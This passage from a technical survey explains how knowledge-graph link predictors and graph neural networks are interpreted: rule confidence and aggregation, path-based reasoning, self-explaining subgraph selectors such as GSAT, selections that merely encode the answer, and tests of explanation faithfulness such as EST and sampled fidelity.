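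A sound test would retrain the model several times each with the explanation removed, with random triples removed and with nothing removed, then compare how often the prediction still ranks first. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the 22.7% and 26.5% that Betz and colleagues reported would take about 2,000 independent predictions per condition. They used 100 in each of five runs.

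Even a well-designed retraining test produces a new model on each run, so it shows how the training method tends to behave without certain facts, not which facts the original model relies on. Kelpie comes closer to identifying those facts because it keeps the rest of the model fixed, although its entity copies also start from random vectors. A researcher choosing which drug to test might start with a simpler check, training the model a few more times to see whether it still predicts the same drug.

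## Predictors that reason by rules and paths

Testing which facts an embedding model relies on requires retraining it, and retraining alone can change the prediction. A rule-based predictor largely avoids this problem because it computes each prediction from the same rules and facts that explain it. Anyone can leave out a fact, repeat the calculation and see what changes.

### What a rule's confidence measures

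A rule has a body, which lists conditions, and a head, which is the conclusion:

$$\underbrace{\text{citizen of}(X, Y)}_{\text{head}} \;\leftarrow\; \underbrace{\text{born in}(X, Z) \,\wedge\, \text{located in}(Z, Y)}_{\text{body}}$$

The letters stand for any entities. Suppose that 100 pairs of a person and a country in the training graph satisfy the body, and that the graph also lists the citizenship for 80 of them. The rule's support is 80, and its confidence is

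$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{pairs that satisfy body and head}}{\text{pairs that satisfy the body}} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

Each new citizenship that the rule predicts gets a score of 0.8, the rule's confidence. This score is not the probability that the prediction is true. The only new facts that the rule can predict from this graph are the other 20 pairs, and the confidence counts all of them as errors. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so some of those pairs may be citizenships that nobody has entered.

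*Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes an alternative from AMIE, an older rule learner. AMIE counts a pair as an error only if the graph lists a different citizenship for the same person. If 12 of the 20 pairs involve people with no listed citizenship, the confidence rises to 80/88, or 0.91.

### How AnyBURL learns and applies rules

AnyBURL, which Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt used to explain embeddings, is itself a link predictor. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe how it works:

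1. Pick a known fact, such as "Ed speaks Dutch".
2. Walk at random through the graph from Ed or from Dutch. One walk goes from Ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and on to Dutch, which is a language of the Netherlands.
3. Replace entities with variables. This walk gives the rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. A shorter walk that stops at the Netherlands gives a rule that keeps two entities: people who live in the Netherlands speak Dutch.
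4. Estimate the rule's confidence from a sample of its matches. Keep the rule if it reproduces at least two training facts and its confidence is above 0.0001.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the time runs out.
6. To answer a query such as (Anna, speaks, ?), find the rules that apply to Anna and combine the confidences of those that predict the same answer.

Rules that name entities are useful even when a general rule covers the same cases. Meilicke and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers, in which the general rule about languages has a confidence of 0.8 and "lives in Germany, so speaks German" has 0.95. The second rule also works if the graph does not list Germany's official language.

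A long rule can look reliable because its body already contains its conclusion. For example, one rule predicts that X is married to Y if X has a son, B has the same son, and B is the spouse of Y. If B and X can be the same person, the rule mostly restates that X is the spouse of Y. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities. On WN18, only 215 of 2,004 apparently strong rules remained under this requirement, and the share of queries whose correct answer ranked first rose from 74% to 94%. AnyBURL does not print the requirement with its rules, so readers need to know about it to interpret them correctly.

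### One rule or all of them

Suppose two rules predict the same fact, one with a confidence of 0.8 and the other with 0.5. AnyBURL's usual method takes the maximum, 0.8. The main alternative, noisy-or, gives a higher score:

$$1 - (1 - 0.8)(1 - 0.5) = 0.9$$

*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisy-or and the maximum both compute the probability that at least one rule is right, but under different assumptions about how the rules are related. Noisy-or treats them as independent, so two rules with confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 are both wrong in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. The maximum assumes the strongest correlation that the two confidences allow. The weaker rule is then never right when the stronger one is wrong, so both rules are wrong in 20% of cases.

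The choice between the maximum and noisy-or can reverse a ranking. Suppose three rules with a confidence of 0.5 each predict one candidate, and a single rule with a confidence of 0.8 predicts another. The first candidate scores 0.5 under the maximum and ranks lower, but scores 0.875 under noisy-or and ranks higher. Noisy-or is reasonable if the three rules are separate evidence, but learned rules often overlap. In one example from Betz and colleagues, a rule predicts that people work for a company in the same place as their university, and another predicts that they work for a company that cooperates with their university. Universities are more likely to cooperate with nearby companies, so the second rule adds less evidence than noisy-or assumes.

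*SAFRAN* (2021) attributes the poor results of noisy-or in practice to this kind of redundancy. Betz and colleagues found that, with AnyBURL's rules, noisy-or had a lower mean reciprocal rank than the maximum on three of four graphs. Applying noisy-or to only the five strongest rules for each candidate did better than the maximum on all four.

With the maximum, a single rule determines each candidate's score, which seems ideal for explanation, but one rule often predicts many candidates, which then tie. Max+ breaks these ties by comparing the candidates' second-strongest rules, then their third-strongest, and so on. On YAGO3-10, a graph of people, places and organisations, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.477 to 0.566. The rule that sets an answer's score is therefore often not the one that ranks it above other candidates, so an explanation of the ranking has to include the first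 rule on which the candidates differ.

The top rule may not be necessary for the prediction either. If someone deletes the birthplace that the 0.8 rule relies on, the 0.5 rule still predicts the same fact. The fact's score falls to 0.5 under both methods, and whether it stays in first place depends on the other candidates.

### Weighting rules by the query

AnyBURL gives a rule the same confidence for every query, but *SLogic* (Le, Son and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better rule depends on the person. A rule based on birthplace may better predict where most people live, while a rule based on workplace better predicts where the head of a large technology company lives.

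SLogic first collects rules from the paths that join the two ends of known facts. It ranks them by the Wilson score, a cautious estimate of confidence that allows for small samples. A rule that is right in 80 of 100 cases gets 0.71, and one that is right in 4 of 5 gets only 0.38. For each query, SLogic takes the best rules that apply to the subject, at most 50 in the experiments. An R-GCN turns the subject's surroundings into a vector, and a second network does the same for the rule's sequence of relations. A third network combines these vectors with the rule's statistics into a score $\phi_i$. The final score of a candidate answer $y$ is

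$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i w_i \tanh\!\big(g_i(y)/\tau\big) \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\phi_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\phi_j/T)}$$

where $g_i(y)$ is the number of paths by which rule $i$ reaches $y$. The function tanh levels off, so hundreds of paths count for little more than a few. The constants $\tau$ and $T$ control how soon it levels off and how strongly the weights favour the best rule. In training, SLogic learns to score rules that lead to the correct answer above rules that look strong overall but lead this subject only to other answers.

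Le and colleagues compare two rules for "located in" on YAGO3-10. Both start from a place where the subject is known to be. The event rule then goes to an event that the place took part in and on to the event's location, while the capital rule goes to the place's capital and on to the capital's location.

| | Wilson score | Score for the film *Old Shatterhand* | Score for the University of Alaska System |
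|---|---|---|---|
| Event rule | 0.85 | -0.35 | -1.64 |
| Capital rule | 0.96 | -2.48 | 0.02 |

With $T$ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the event rule gets about 70 times the capital rule's weight for the film, and the capital rule gets about 28 times the event rule's weight for the university. A fixed ranking would have put the capital rule first in both cases.

The weights show how much each rule contributes, but not why. Le and colleagues suggest that the event rule gets more weight because the film's neighbours are mostly actors and other film entities. Checking this would require an explainer for the R-GCN. The event rule is also a strange basis for predicting a film's location, even though it led to the correct answer.

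Weighting the rules with the networks instead of the Wilson score raised the mean reciprocal rank by 18% to 34%, depending on the graph. The largest gain was on YAGO3-10, where removing only the R-GCN lowered performance by 9.5%. If both figures are relative changes, SLogic without the R-GCN would still beat the Wilson score by about 21%. In that version, a rule's score doesn't depend on the subject's surroundings, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning better general weights.

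### Rules as random walks

*MPRM* (Li, Wang and Cai, 2025) redefines a rule's confidence as the probability that a random walk applying the rule ends at a correct answer, averaged over all known facts of the relation in the rule's head. The walk starts at the query's subject and follows the relations in the rule's body in order, choosing a link at random when several have the required relation.

Suppose a rule predicts that people have the same citizenship as their colleagues. A French woman has ten colleagues: seven French, one Spanish, one Italian and one Peruvian. The standard definition counts four pairs for her, one for each country, and only the French pair is correct. The random walk reaches France with a probability of 0.7, which better reflects the evidence.

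The new definition also gives higher confidence to rules that apply often. If the graph contains 400 citizenships and the birthplace rule correctly predicts 80 of them, its confidence is 80/400 = 0.2, assuming one birthplace and one country per person. A rule that applies to only one person and is right has a standard confidence of 1, but under the new definition it gets 1/400 = 0.0025. This keeps a rule from scoring high because of one lucky match, but it also gives little weight to rules that are rare and perfectly reliable.

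MPRM samples up to 100 facts per relation, searches for paths between the two entities in each fact, and adds up the probabilities of the paths as it finds them. This took 22 seconds on one processor for YAGO3-10, which has more than a million facts, and almost ten minutes for FB15k-237, where entities have more links.

For each query, MPRM adds up the contributions of up to 300 rules, which is far too many to read comfortably. Li and colleagues found similar accuracy when they used only the largest contribution, so the version that is easier to explain may lose little accuracy.

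### Following one path or adding up all of them

Some neural models predict by moving through the graph, without first learning a list of rules. MINERVA, from 2018, trains an agent to walk link by link, as REx does, but the entity it reaches is the model's answer. To rank several answers, the model keeps many walks at once, and the best walk to each answer serves as that answer's explanation. He, Yu and Wang (2025) point out in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Symbolic Reasoning for Knowledge Base Completion* that such agents are hard to train because they rarely receive a reward.

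The model reaches its answer by following this path, so nobody has to search for the path afterwards. The path shows which links the agent followed, but not why. A neural network chose each link, and its choices are as hard to explain as those of any other neural network. Unlike a rule, the path also doesn't come with a count of how often similar paths lead to correct answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, use all paths up to a certain length. The simplest version of their idea multiplies the numbers on the links of each path and adds up the products, as Power-Link does. Suppose two paths lead from $u$ to $v$ and share their last link:

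$$u \xrightarrow{0.9} a \xrightarrow{0.8} c \xrightarrow{0.5} v \qquad\text{and}\qquad u \xrightarrow{0.5} b \xrightarrow{0.6} c \xrightarrow{0.5} v$$

The products are 0.36 and 0.15, for a total of 0.51. The Bellman–Ford algorithm gets the same result without listing the paths. It first adds up what arrives at $c$, which is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, and then multiplies the sum by 0.5. In general, it repeats

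$$h^{(t)}(v) = \sum_{(x, r, v)} h^{(t-1)}(x)\; w(x, r, v) \;+\; h^{(0)}(v)$$

where the sum covers all links that end at $v$, $w$ is the number on a link, and $h^{(0)}$ is 1 for the query's subject and 0 for all other entities. Each round extends every path by one link, so the work does not grow with the number of paths, which can be enormous.

In this simple version, the first path contributes 71% of the score and the second 29%. The actual model, NBFNet, replaces the numbers with vectors, and the multiplication and addition with learned functions. These functions need not satisfy the algebraic laws that make the step-by-step calculation equal to a sum over separate paths, so a path no longer has an exact share of the score.

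Zhu and colleagues therefore recover the most important paths afterwards, from the gradients of the prediction. Like occlusion, gradients can give two paths a score of zero when either one would be enough. NBFNet is thus only partly readable, because its calculation follows paths but finding out which ones mattered takes a post-hoc explanation, with the same weaknesses as for other GNNs. Le and colleagues add that weights for individual paths are not general rules that people can read and check.

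### Whether people find the rules reasonable

A rule learner's model is hard to understand as a whole, though its individual predictions may be easy to follow. Eiter and colleagues note that no expert could review the millions of rules such programs often produce. Their figures imply that running AnyBURL for one hour on FB15k-237 produces about 6 million rules, or more than 20 for every training fact. On Nations, a graph of 14 countries with 1,592 training facts, it produces about 31 million. Pruning to 1% of the rules would still leave tens of thousands on FB15k-237 and hundreds of thousands on Nations.

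Many rules also describe coincidences in the data. Li and colleagues found that AnyBURL had learned a rule, with a confidence of 0.833, that people are female if they acted in a film with someone married to Sandra Bullock. MPRM avoids such rules because its rules never include specific entities, but general rules can be coincidental too. One predicts that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. The rule holds for *Victor/Victoria*, which Blake Edwards produced and in which his wife Julie Andrews starred, but being married to the producer does not put someone in a film.

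The film example comes from *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, in which Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate such reasoning. They took 15,458 rules that AnyBURL had learned with a confidence of at least 0.01 and showed annotators up to ten real paths for each. Ten people rated each path as reasonable (1), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The rule about producers' spouses got 0, while paths such as "Tom Waits is a pianist, and pianists use pianos, so he plays the piano" got 1. These rules averaged only about 0.22.

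Lv and colleagues then used the ratings to score the best path each model found for each test fact. They used rough averages for rules that nobody had rated individually.

| Model | Test facts for which it found a path | Average rating of the paths |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 98.9% | 0.38 |
| NeuralLP | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| MINERVA | 70.7% | 0.28 |
| Best-rated path in the graph | 99.9% | 0.63 |

NeuralLP, which learns rules with a neural network, seems to do better than even the best available paths because it found paths for only a tenth of the facts, presumably those with an obvious reason. The last row also shows that poor explanations are partly due to the graph. Many facts have no fully reasonable path of up to three links, so a model that predicts them has to rely on weaker evidence.

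He et al. reused these ratings in 2025 to compare the rules themselves, regardless of how often a model applies them. Their own method, LeSR, shows a language model small pieces of the graph, asks it to propose general rules, and learns a weight for each rule. They tested it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, all now old models.

| Learner | Rules learned | Rules with a human rating | Average rating |
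|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 116,938 | 5,930 | 0.305 |
| NeuralLP | 1,544 | 39 | 0.764 |
| RNNLogic | 17,900 | 2,489 | 0.219 |
| LeSR with GPT-3.5 | 794 | 406 | 0.428 |
| LeSR with GPT-4 | 1,406 | 1,106 | 0.378 |
| LeSR with Gemini 1.5 | 1,657 | 840 | 0.376 |

The averages range from 0.22 to 0.76, so rules are not self-explanatory in general. But the highest average comes from only 39 rules. He and colleagues also treat a large share of rated rules as a sign of quality, which puts AnyBURL at a disadvantage because it learns many rules that name entities, and the annotators never rated such rules. An unrated rule may therefore still be sensible.

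An explanation can be rated low and still represent the model accurately. If AnyBURL ranks an answer first because of the Sandra Bullock rule, that rule is the true reason for the prediction, and a reader who sees it can reject the prediction. LeSR's rules are rated higher but do not fully account for its predictions, because LeSR adds a score from the embedding model RotatE to cover cases that the rules miss. An answer can therefore rank first for reasons that appear in none of the rules.

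## Networks that select the subgraph they predict from

Some GNNs first select a small part of the graph and then predict from that part alone. This design is meant to avoid the need for a post-hoc explainer, which has to work out what a finished network relied on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as one of the two main designs for self-explaining GNNs. The other is to find patterns that recur across many graphs.

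A subgraph-selecting network has two parts. The selector $e$ reads the whole graph and gives every link or node a score between 0 and 1. The predictor $g$ receives only what the selector keeps and outputs a class:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Training adjusts the subgraph selector and the predictor together, so the predictor learns to work with partial graphs. A post-hoc explainer instead feeds partial graphs to a network trained on whole graphs.

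### How GSAT limits what reaches the predictor

The best-known network of this kind is GSAT (graph stochastic attention), from Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. It makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for each node from the whole graph.
2. A small network turns the vectors at the two ends of each link $e$ into a probability $p_e$.
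3. During training, each link stays in the graph with probability $p_e$, with a new random draw every time.
4. The same GNN, with a different last layer, predicts the class from the thinned graph $G_S$.

Training minimises

$$-\log P(y \mid G_S) \;+\; \beta \sum_e \Big( p_e \log \frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e) \log \frac{1-p_e}{1-r} \Big)$$

The first term is the prediction loss. The second limits how much information about the graph gets through. It is zero when every link has the same probability $r$ of being kept, because links are then dropped at random. With the default $r = 0.7$, a link that is always kept adds $0.36\beta$ to the loss, and one that is always dropped adds $1.20\beta$. A link therefore gets a probability near 1 only if keeping it reliably reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the second term. The links with the highest probabilities are the explanation.

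There were two reasons to expect this explanation to be faithful by construction. First, the predictor never sees the rest of the graph. Second, Miao and colleagues prove that if a certain subgraph determines the label, apart from random errors, and each label has its own subgraph, then selecting this subgraph is an optimal solution to the problem that their training loss approximates.

In the first tests, on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, GSAT's scores picked out the chemical groups thought to be responsible for mutagenicity with an AUC of 99.6, compared with 62.0 for GNNExplainer and 60.9 for PGExplainer. On three standard datasets, GSAT also predicted about as well as the same GNN without a selector.

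### The smallest subgraph that keeps the class

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which subgraphs these networks select when training succeeds completely. The analysis assumes that the network is always right, that its scores are all-or-nothing, and that the predictor would correctly label any subgraph it received. Under these assumptions, the losses of GSAT and several similar networks are lowest exactly when the selection is a trivial explanation, meaning a smallest subgraph that the network puts in the same class as the whole graph.

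In the example of the paper with five links, the only trivial explanation is author a1, which is sufficient alone but not together with citation c2. A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation. It must preserve the class whichever other parts of the graph are added to it, and removing any of its links must break that guarantee. The example has four prime implicants: a1 with a2, a1 with c1, a1 with k1, and the three links a2, c1 and k1.

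The two kinds of explanation coincide when the class depends on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms. Once the pattern is present, adding more of the graph can't remove it. Many benchmarks for explainers use tasks of this type, and trivial explanations are good explanations for those tasks.

Trivial explanations can reveal little on other tasks too. Suppose one model checks whether a graph has at least one link and another checks whether every node has a link. Both output yes for a triangle, and any single link is a trivial explanation for both, because a lone link with its two end nodes passes either test. A reader therefore cannot tell from the explanation which rule the model follows. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them are linked, the second model outputs no. A reader would expect the unlinked node as the explanation, but any of the three nodes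 is a trivial explanation, since each has no links when taken alone.

A trivial explanation can also have zero faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity in a harmonic mean, as the characterization score does, so faithfulness is zero if either is zero. In a graph with several links, any single link is sufficient for the model that checks for at least one. Its necessity is zero, because the other links keep the answer the same when it is removed. Only an explanation that contains every link would score above zero. A score of zero is harsh for a single link, because the link is a correct reason for the prediction, even though it leaves out the alternatives.

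Prime implicants and fully faithful explanations would reveal more, but they can be nearly as large as the graph and are generally impractical to find. Azzolin and colleagues instead add a second channel for patterns that a subgraph expresses badly, such as counts. This channel sums the features of all nodes and applies a linear model with few non-zero weights, which can express a rule like "at least two red nodes". A small network combines the outputs of the two channels.

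| Dataset | GSAT | GSAT with rules | Channel used |
|---|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue nodes? | 99 | 100 | rules |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes? | 99 | 100 | both |
| Which planted pattern? | 93 | 93 | subgraph |
| AIDS (molecules) | 97 | 99 | rules |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 79 | 79 | subgraph |
| BBBP (molecules) | 66 | 65 | subgraph, in 9 of 10 runs |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 86 | 87 | rules |
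| MNIST75sp (images of digits) | 94 | 94 | subgraph |

The figures are accuracies, except for AIDS (F1) and BBBP (AUC). The gains on real data are within the variation between runs, so the second channel has little effect on accuracy. Its main benefit is showing what kind of evidence the task needs. On the three artificial datasets, the network selected the channels the task requires. When Azzolin and colleagues switched off the rule channel on the first of these, accuracy fell to chance (50%).

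The rules also helped on some graphs that differed from those in training. With SMGNN, a network from the same paper that penalises the size of the selection, accuracy on the task with a cycle and red nodes rose from 55% to 93% on one changed test set and from 75% to 98% on another. On the planted patterns, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% on one but fell from 62% to 43% on the other.

A linear rule is only as readable as the features it uses. "At least two red nodes" is clear, but the features in Graph-SST2 are language-model vectors whose entries have no individual meaning. The weights there show that the network can predict without the graph, but they don't identify which words it relied on.

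### A selection that only passes on the answer

The 2025 analysis assumes that the predictor would correctly label any subgraph, but training does not enforce this. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* that without this assumption, a network can predict perfectly while its explanation is unrelated to how it predicts.

Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant. A network can solve the task as follows:

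- The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It keeps only the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and only the green node otherwise.
- The predictor answers "yes" if it receives violet and "no" if it receives green.

The network's predictions are always correct, and its explanation is always a green or violet node. These nodes are the same in every graph, so only the choice between them carries information about the answer. The predictor receives only the selection, as designed, but the selector processes the whole graph and can determine the answer before selecting anything.

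The training loss can even favour this solution. If we apply GSAT's formula to nodes, keeping one node for certain and leaving the rest at probability $r$ gives a penalty of $\log(1/r)$, the lowest possible for an explanation with at least one node. Keeping all 60 blue nodes of a graph would be a more faithful explanation, but its penalty is 60 times as large. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the green-and-violet solution is optimal for GSAT, SMGNN and three other networks. This is consistent with the theorem of Miao and colleagues, which shows that the true pattern is an optimal selection but not that it is the only one. A node that encodes the label can be equally optimal because it also conveys only the label.

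The code is also arbitrary, because swapping green and violet in both parts of the network leaves every prediction the same. Two equally accurate networks can therefore give the same explanation for opposite answers. A code can also use nodes that don't occur in every graph, as long as each class has its own set of subgraphs and every graph in the class contains at least one of them. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true pattern, the loss from using them is never higher than the loss from using the true pattern.

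The problem also occurs outside graphs. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), Jethani and colleagues first identified it in 2021 in networks that select input features. They also described a partial version, in which one feature determines which others the model uses. The selector can then leave out the determining feature, because the choice of the other features reveals which way it decided.

### Why common scores miss it, and how EST finds it

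Suppose a graph has more red than blue nodes, so the selector keeps green. The usual tests give the following results:

- Fidelity- keeps only the green node and runs the network again. There are now zero red and zero blue nodes, so blue does not outnumber red, the selector keeps green and the answer is still "no". The explanation passes as sufficient.
- Fidelity+ removes the green node. The predictor no longer receives a signal it knows and becomes uncertain, so the explanation passes as necessary too.
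- Deleting random links outside the explanation leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged, and the answer with them.

Necessity scores are unsuitable for this problem in general, because the predictor depends on the green node even though that node is not why the network output "no".

The extension sufficiency test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose, keeps the explanation and varies everything else:

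$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $G'$ is any graph between the explanation and the full graph, and $d$ measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation contains everything that matters, no $G'$ should change the prediction. EST tests a random sample of these graphs. For each sample, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, does the same for the remaining links, and runs the whole network. It then records the largest change across the samples.

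With two red nodes and one blue node, one draw in eight keeps the blue node and removes both red ones. The selector then stops choosing green, and the prediction changes. Over 50 draws, EST has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one such draw.

Explanations of this kind can also be planted, for example to hide the use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues tested the scores on planted explanations. The table gives the percentage that each score rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 changes per graph. A good score should reject nearly all of them.

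| Dataset | Fidelity- | Fidelity+ | Random link deletion | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

EST did best on all four datasets, but it missed half of the explanations on the coloured nodes. Random sampling probably accounts for much of this. In a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, only 1.8% of draws leave more blue than red nodes, so at least one of 50 draws does so about 59% of the time. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, that falls to less than 0.1%. More draws help slowly, and the rejection rate eventually reached about 65%.

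A score could also reject many bad explanations by rejecting almost everything. Azzolin and colleagues checked this with explanations that contained all the relevant nodes. EST rejected 1% to 7% of them. A score that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 35% to 93%, so its high rejection rates on digits and molecules are weak evidence that it can detect bad explanations.

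EST is stricter than sufficiency as defined for Fidelity-. In the example with five links, EST would reject a1 because of c2, although a1 contributes to the score. A rejection may therefore mean that the explanation is incomplete rather than unrelated to the prediction, or that the network reacts to an unusual graph. EST does not penalize superfluous links, so the whole graph always passes, as it does with Fidelity-.

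### What happens in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained networks in the usual way, with settings that favour small explanations. DIR, the third network in the table below, keeps a fixed share of the nodes, here 10%. The last column describes examples from individual training runs.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet for "no", nothing for "yes" |
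| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation or filler words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |

Networks can thus learn meaningless selections without anyone planting them, but they don't always do so. SMGNN selected the background for digits but sensible words for sentences. The first row shows that even an empty selection can serve as a code. GSAT's single red or blue node looks more relevant than a green one, but it doesn't show that the network has to count all the red and blue nodes.

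The size penalty can be too weak or too strong. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that a weak penalty lets irrelevant links into the explanation, while Azzolin and colleagues found meaningless selections under a strong one. When Tai and colleagues raised the penalty in SMGNN on an artificial dataset, the model's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%, and the scores of the truly important links became less stable.

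Tai and colleagues measured stability by running a network again on its own explanation, which often produces a different explanation. The scores that change are mostly those of unimportant links, so the researchers lower each link's score in proportion to its change. Across four networks and four datasets, this always brought the explanations closer to the known correct ones, by up to 3.9 points of AUC, for about 5% more computation. The method would not detect a code, however, because the selector in the example with coloured nodes chooses green again when given only the green node, which makes its explanation perfectly stable.

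### What carries over to graphs with several relations

In most of these experiments, the networks classify whole graphs that have a single type of link, such as molecules or sentences. Azzolin and colleagues argue that their findings apply directly to node classification, for instance when each node's class depends on whether it has more red or more blue neighbours. In a May 2026 talk, they extended the claim to graph transformers and graph foundation models. *Graph Stochastic Neural Process for Inductive Few-shot Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) already applies GSAT's objective to typed graphs, using it to predict missing links in knowledge graphs.

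The mechanism needs only a selector that receives more information than it passes on and a few subgraphs that are always available, which typed graphs readily supply. Suppose every transaction in a shop's graph links to a buyer account and a shipping address. The selector could use all the evidence to detect fraud, then keep the address link for fraud and the account link for everything else. The predictor would only have to check which relation it had received, and an R-GCN could easily learn to do this. An analyst would read that the fraud flags are based on shipping addresses. This is harder to recognise as nonsense than a green node or a comma, because an address could be a real reason to flag a transaction.

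How often training produces such codes on typed graphs is an open question. One warning sign would be that a second, equally accurate training run selects the opposite relations for the same transactions.

Relations could also make EST more efficient. Random draws rarely remove all the red nodes from a large graph, but an analyst with four relations can keep the explanation and use 16 runs to delete every combination of relations from the rest of the graph. This is RACE's search with the explanation held fixed. As with RACE, some changes in the prediction could come from the unfamiliar input.

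Like PGExplainer, GSAT would also need the relation type as an extra input when it scores links.

A selection can encode the answer only if it varies from one prediction to the next. HAN uses the same meta-path weights for every node, so those weights cannot encode the class of a particular paper. Its attention weights for individual neighbours do vary from node to node, so they could encode the class.

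## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explainer always returns an explanation, even if the model did not rely on the links it picks out, so explanations need to be tested. The usual test, called fidelity, is to delete some links, rerun the trained model and compare the outputs. The main problem is that a graph with links missing may be unlike any the model was trained on, so the output can change even if the deleted links did not matter to the original prediction.

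### Deleted links and unfamiliar inputs

This can happen in networks that average over neighbours. Suppose a paper has three authors, with values of 4, 1 and 1. The model averages these values, and a higher average makes it more likely to predict "databases".

| Authors kept | Average |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 4, 1 | 2.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |

Deleting the link to an author with a value of 1 raises the average from 2 to 2.5, because each remaining link gets more weight. A deletion test would count this link as evidence against "databases", although its value is positive. If $n$ neighbours have an average of $m$, deleting one with value $x$ changes the average by $(m-x)/(n-1)$. The test therefore shows whether a neighbour is above or below the average, and a link with exactly the average value seems irrelevant.

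Keeping only the explanation causes a different problem. Suppose each paper in the training data has 16 neighbours with independent values. The average of those values has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single value. If the explanation keeps only one link, the next layer's input is typically four times as far from the mean as in training, and the layer's output may not be sensible because it wasn't trained on such inputs.

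A nitro group, the standard explanation for why a molecule is mutagenic, has three atoms, while the average molecule in the MUTAG dataset has 30. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) found that a trained network's vectors for such fragments were closer to its vectors for harmless molecules than to its vectors for toxic ones. The network classified the fragments as harmless, which counts against the explanation under Fidelity-.

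Their clearest evidence comes from 2,000 artificial graphs that contained either small houses or small grids. They deleted links from least to most important, starting with those outside the houses and grids. These links don't affect the label, but deleting them made the trained network less accurate. After further training on graphs with the same deletions, the network lost no accuracy, so the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

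Rankings based on fidelity can therefore be badly wrong. On another artificial dataset, choosing links at random had the highest fidelity of all the methods tested. On images of the digits 0 and 1, a ranking that put the correct links last scored highest.

### Deleting a few links at a time

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes to keep the altered graphs close to the original by sampling many small removals:

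$$\text{Fidelity+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(G) - p(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1})\,\big] \qquad\quad \text{Fidelity-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(G) - p(E \cup R_{\alpha_2})\,\big]$$

Here $E_{\alpha_1}$ contains each link of the explanation $E$ with probability $\alpha_1$, and $R_{\alpha_2}$ contains each of the other links with probability $\alpha_2$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over samples and predictions. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the original scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ the model always receives the full graph, so nothing is unfamiliar but both scores are zero. The experiments used 0.1 and 0.9, with 50 samples. (EST, the test for self-explaining networks, draws similar samples but records the largest change.)

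To test the scores, the researchers took graphs with known explanations and damaged those explanations by removing correct links and adding wrong ones. A good score should get steadily worse as the damage grows, so the rank correlation between score and damage, given in the table, should be -1 for Fidelity+ and +1 for Fidelity-. GCN and GIN are two common types of GNN.

| Dataset | Network | Fidelity+, original | Fidelity+, sampled | Fidelity-, original | Fidelity-, sampled |
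|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | GCN | 0.23 | -0.99 | -0.21 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | GCN | 0.10 | -1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | -0.92 | -1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | GCN | -0.19 | -1.00 | -0.28 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Cycles | GIN | 0.20 | -1.00 | -0.23 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 | -0.99 |
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | -0.84 | -1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
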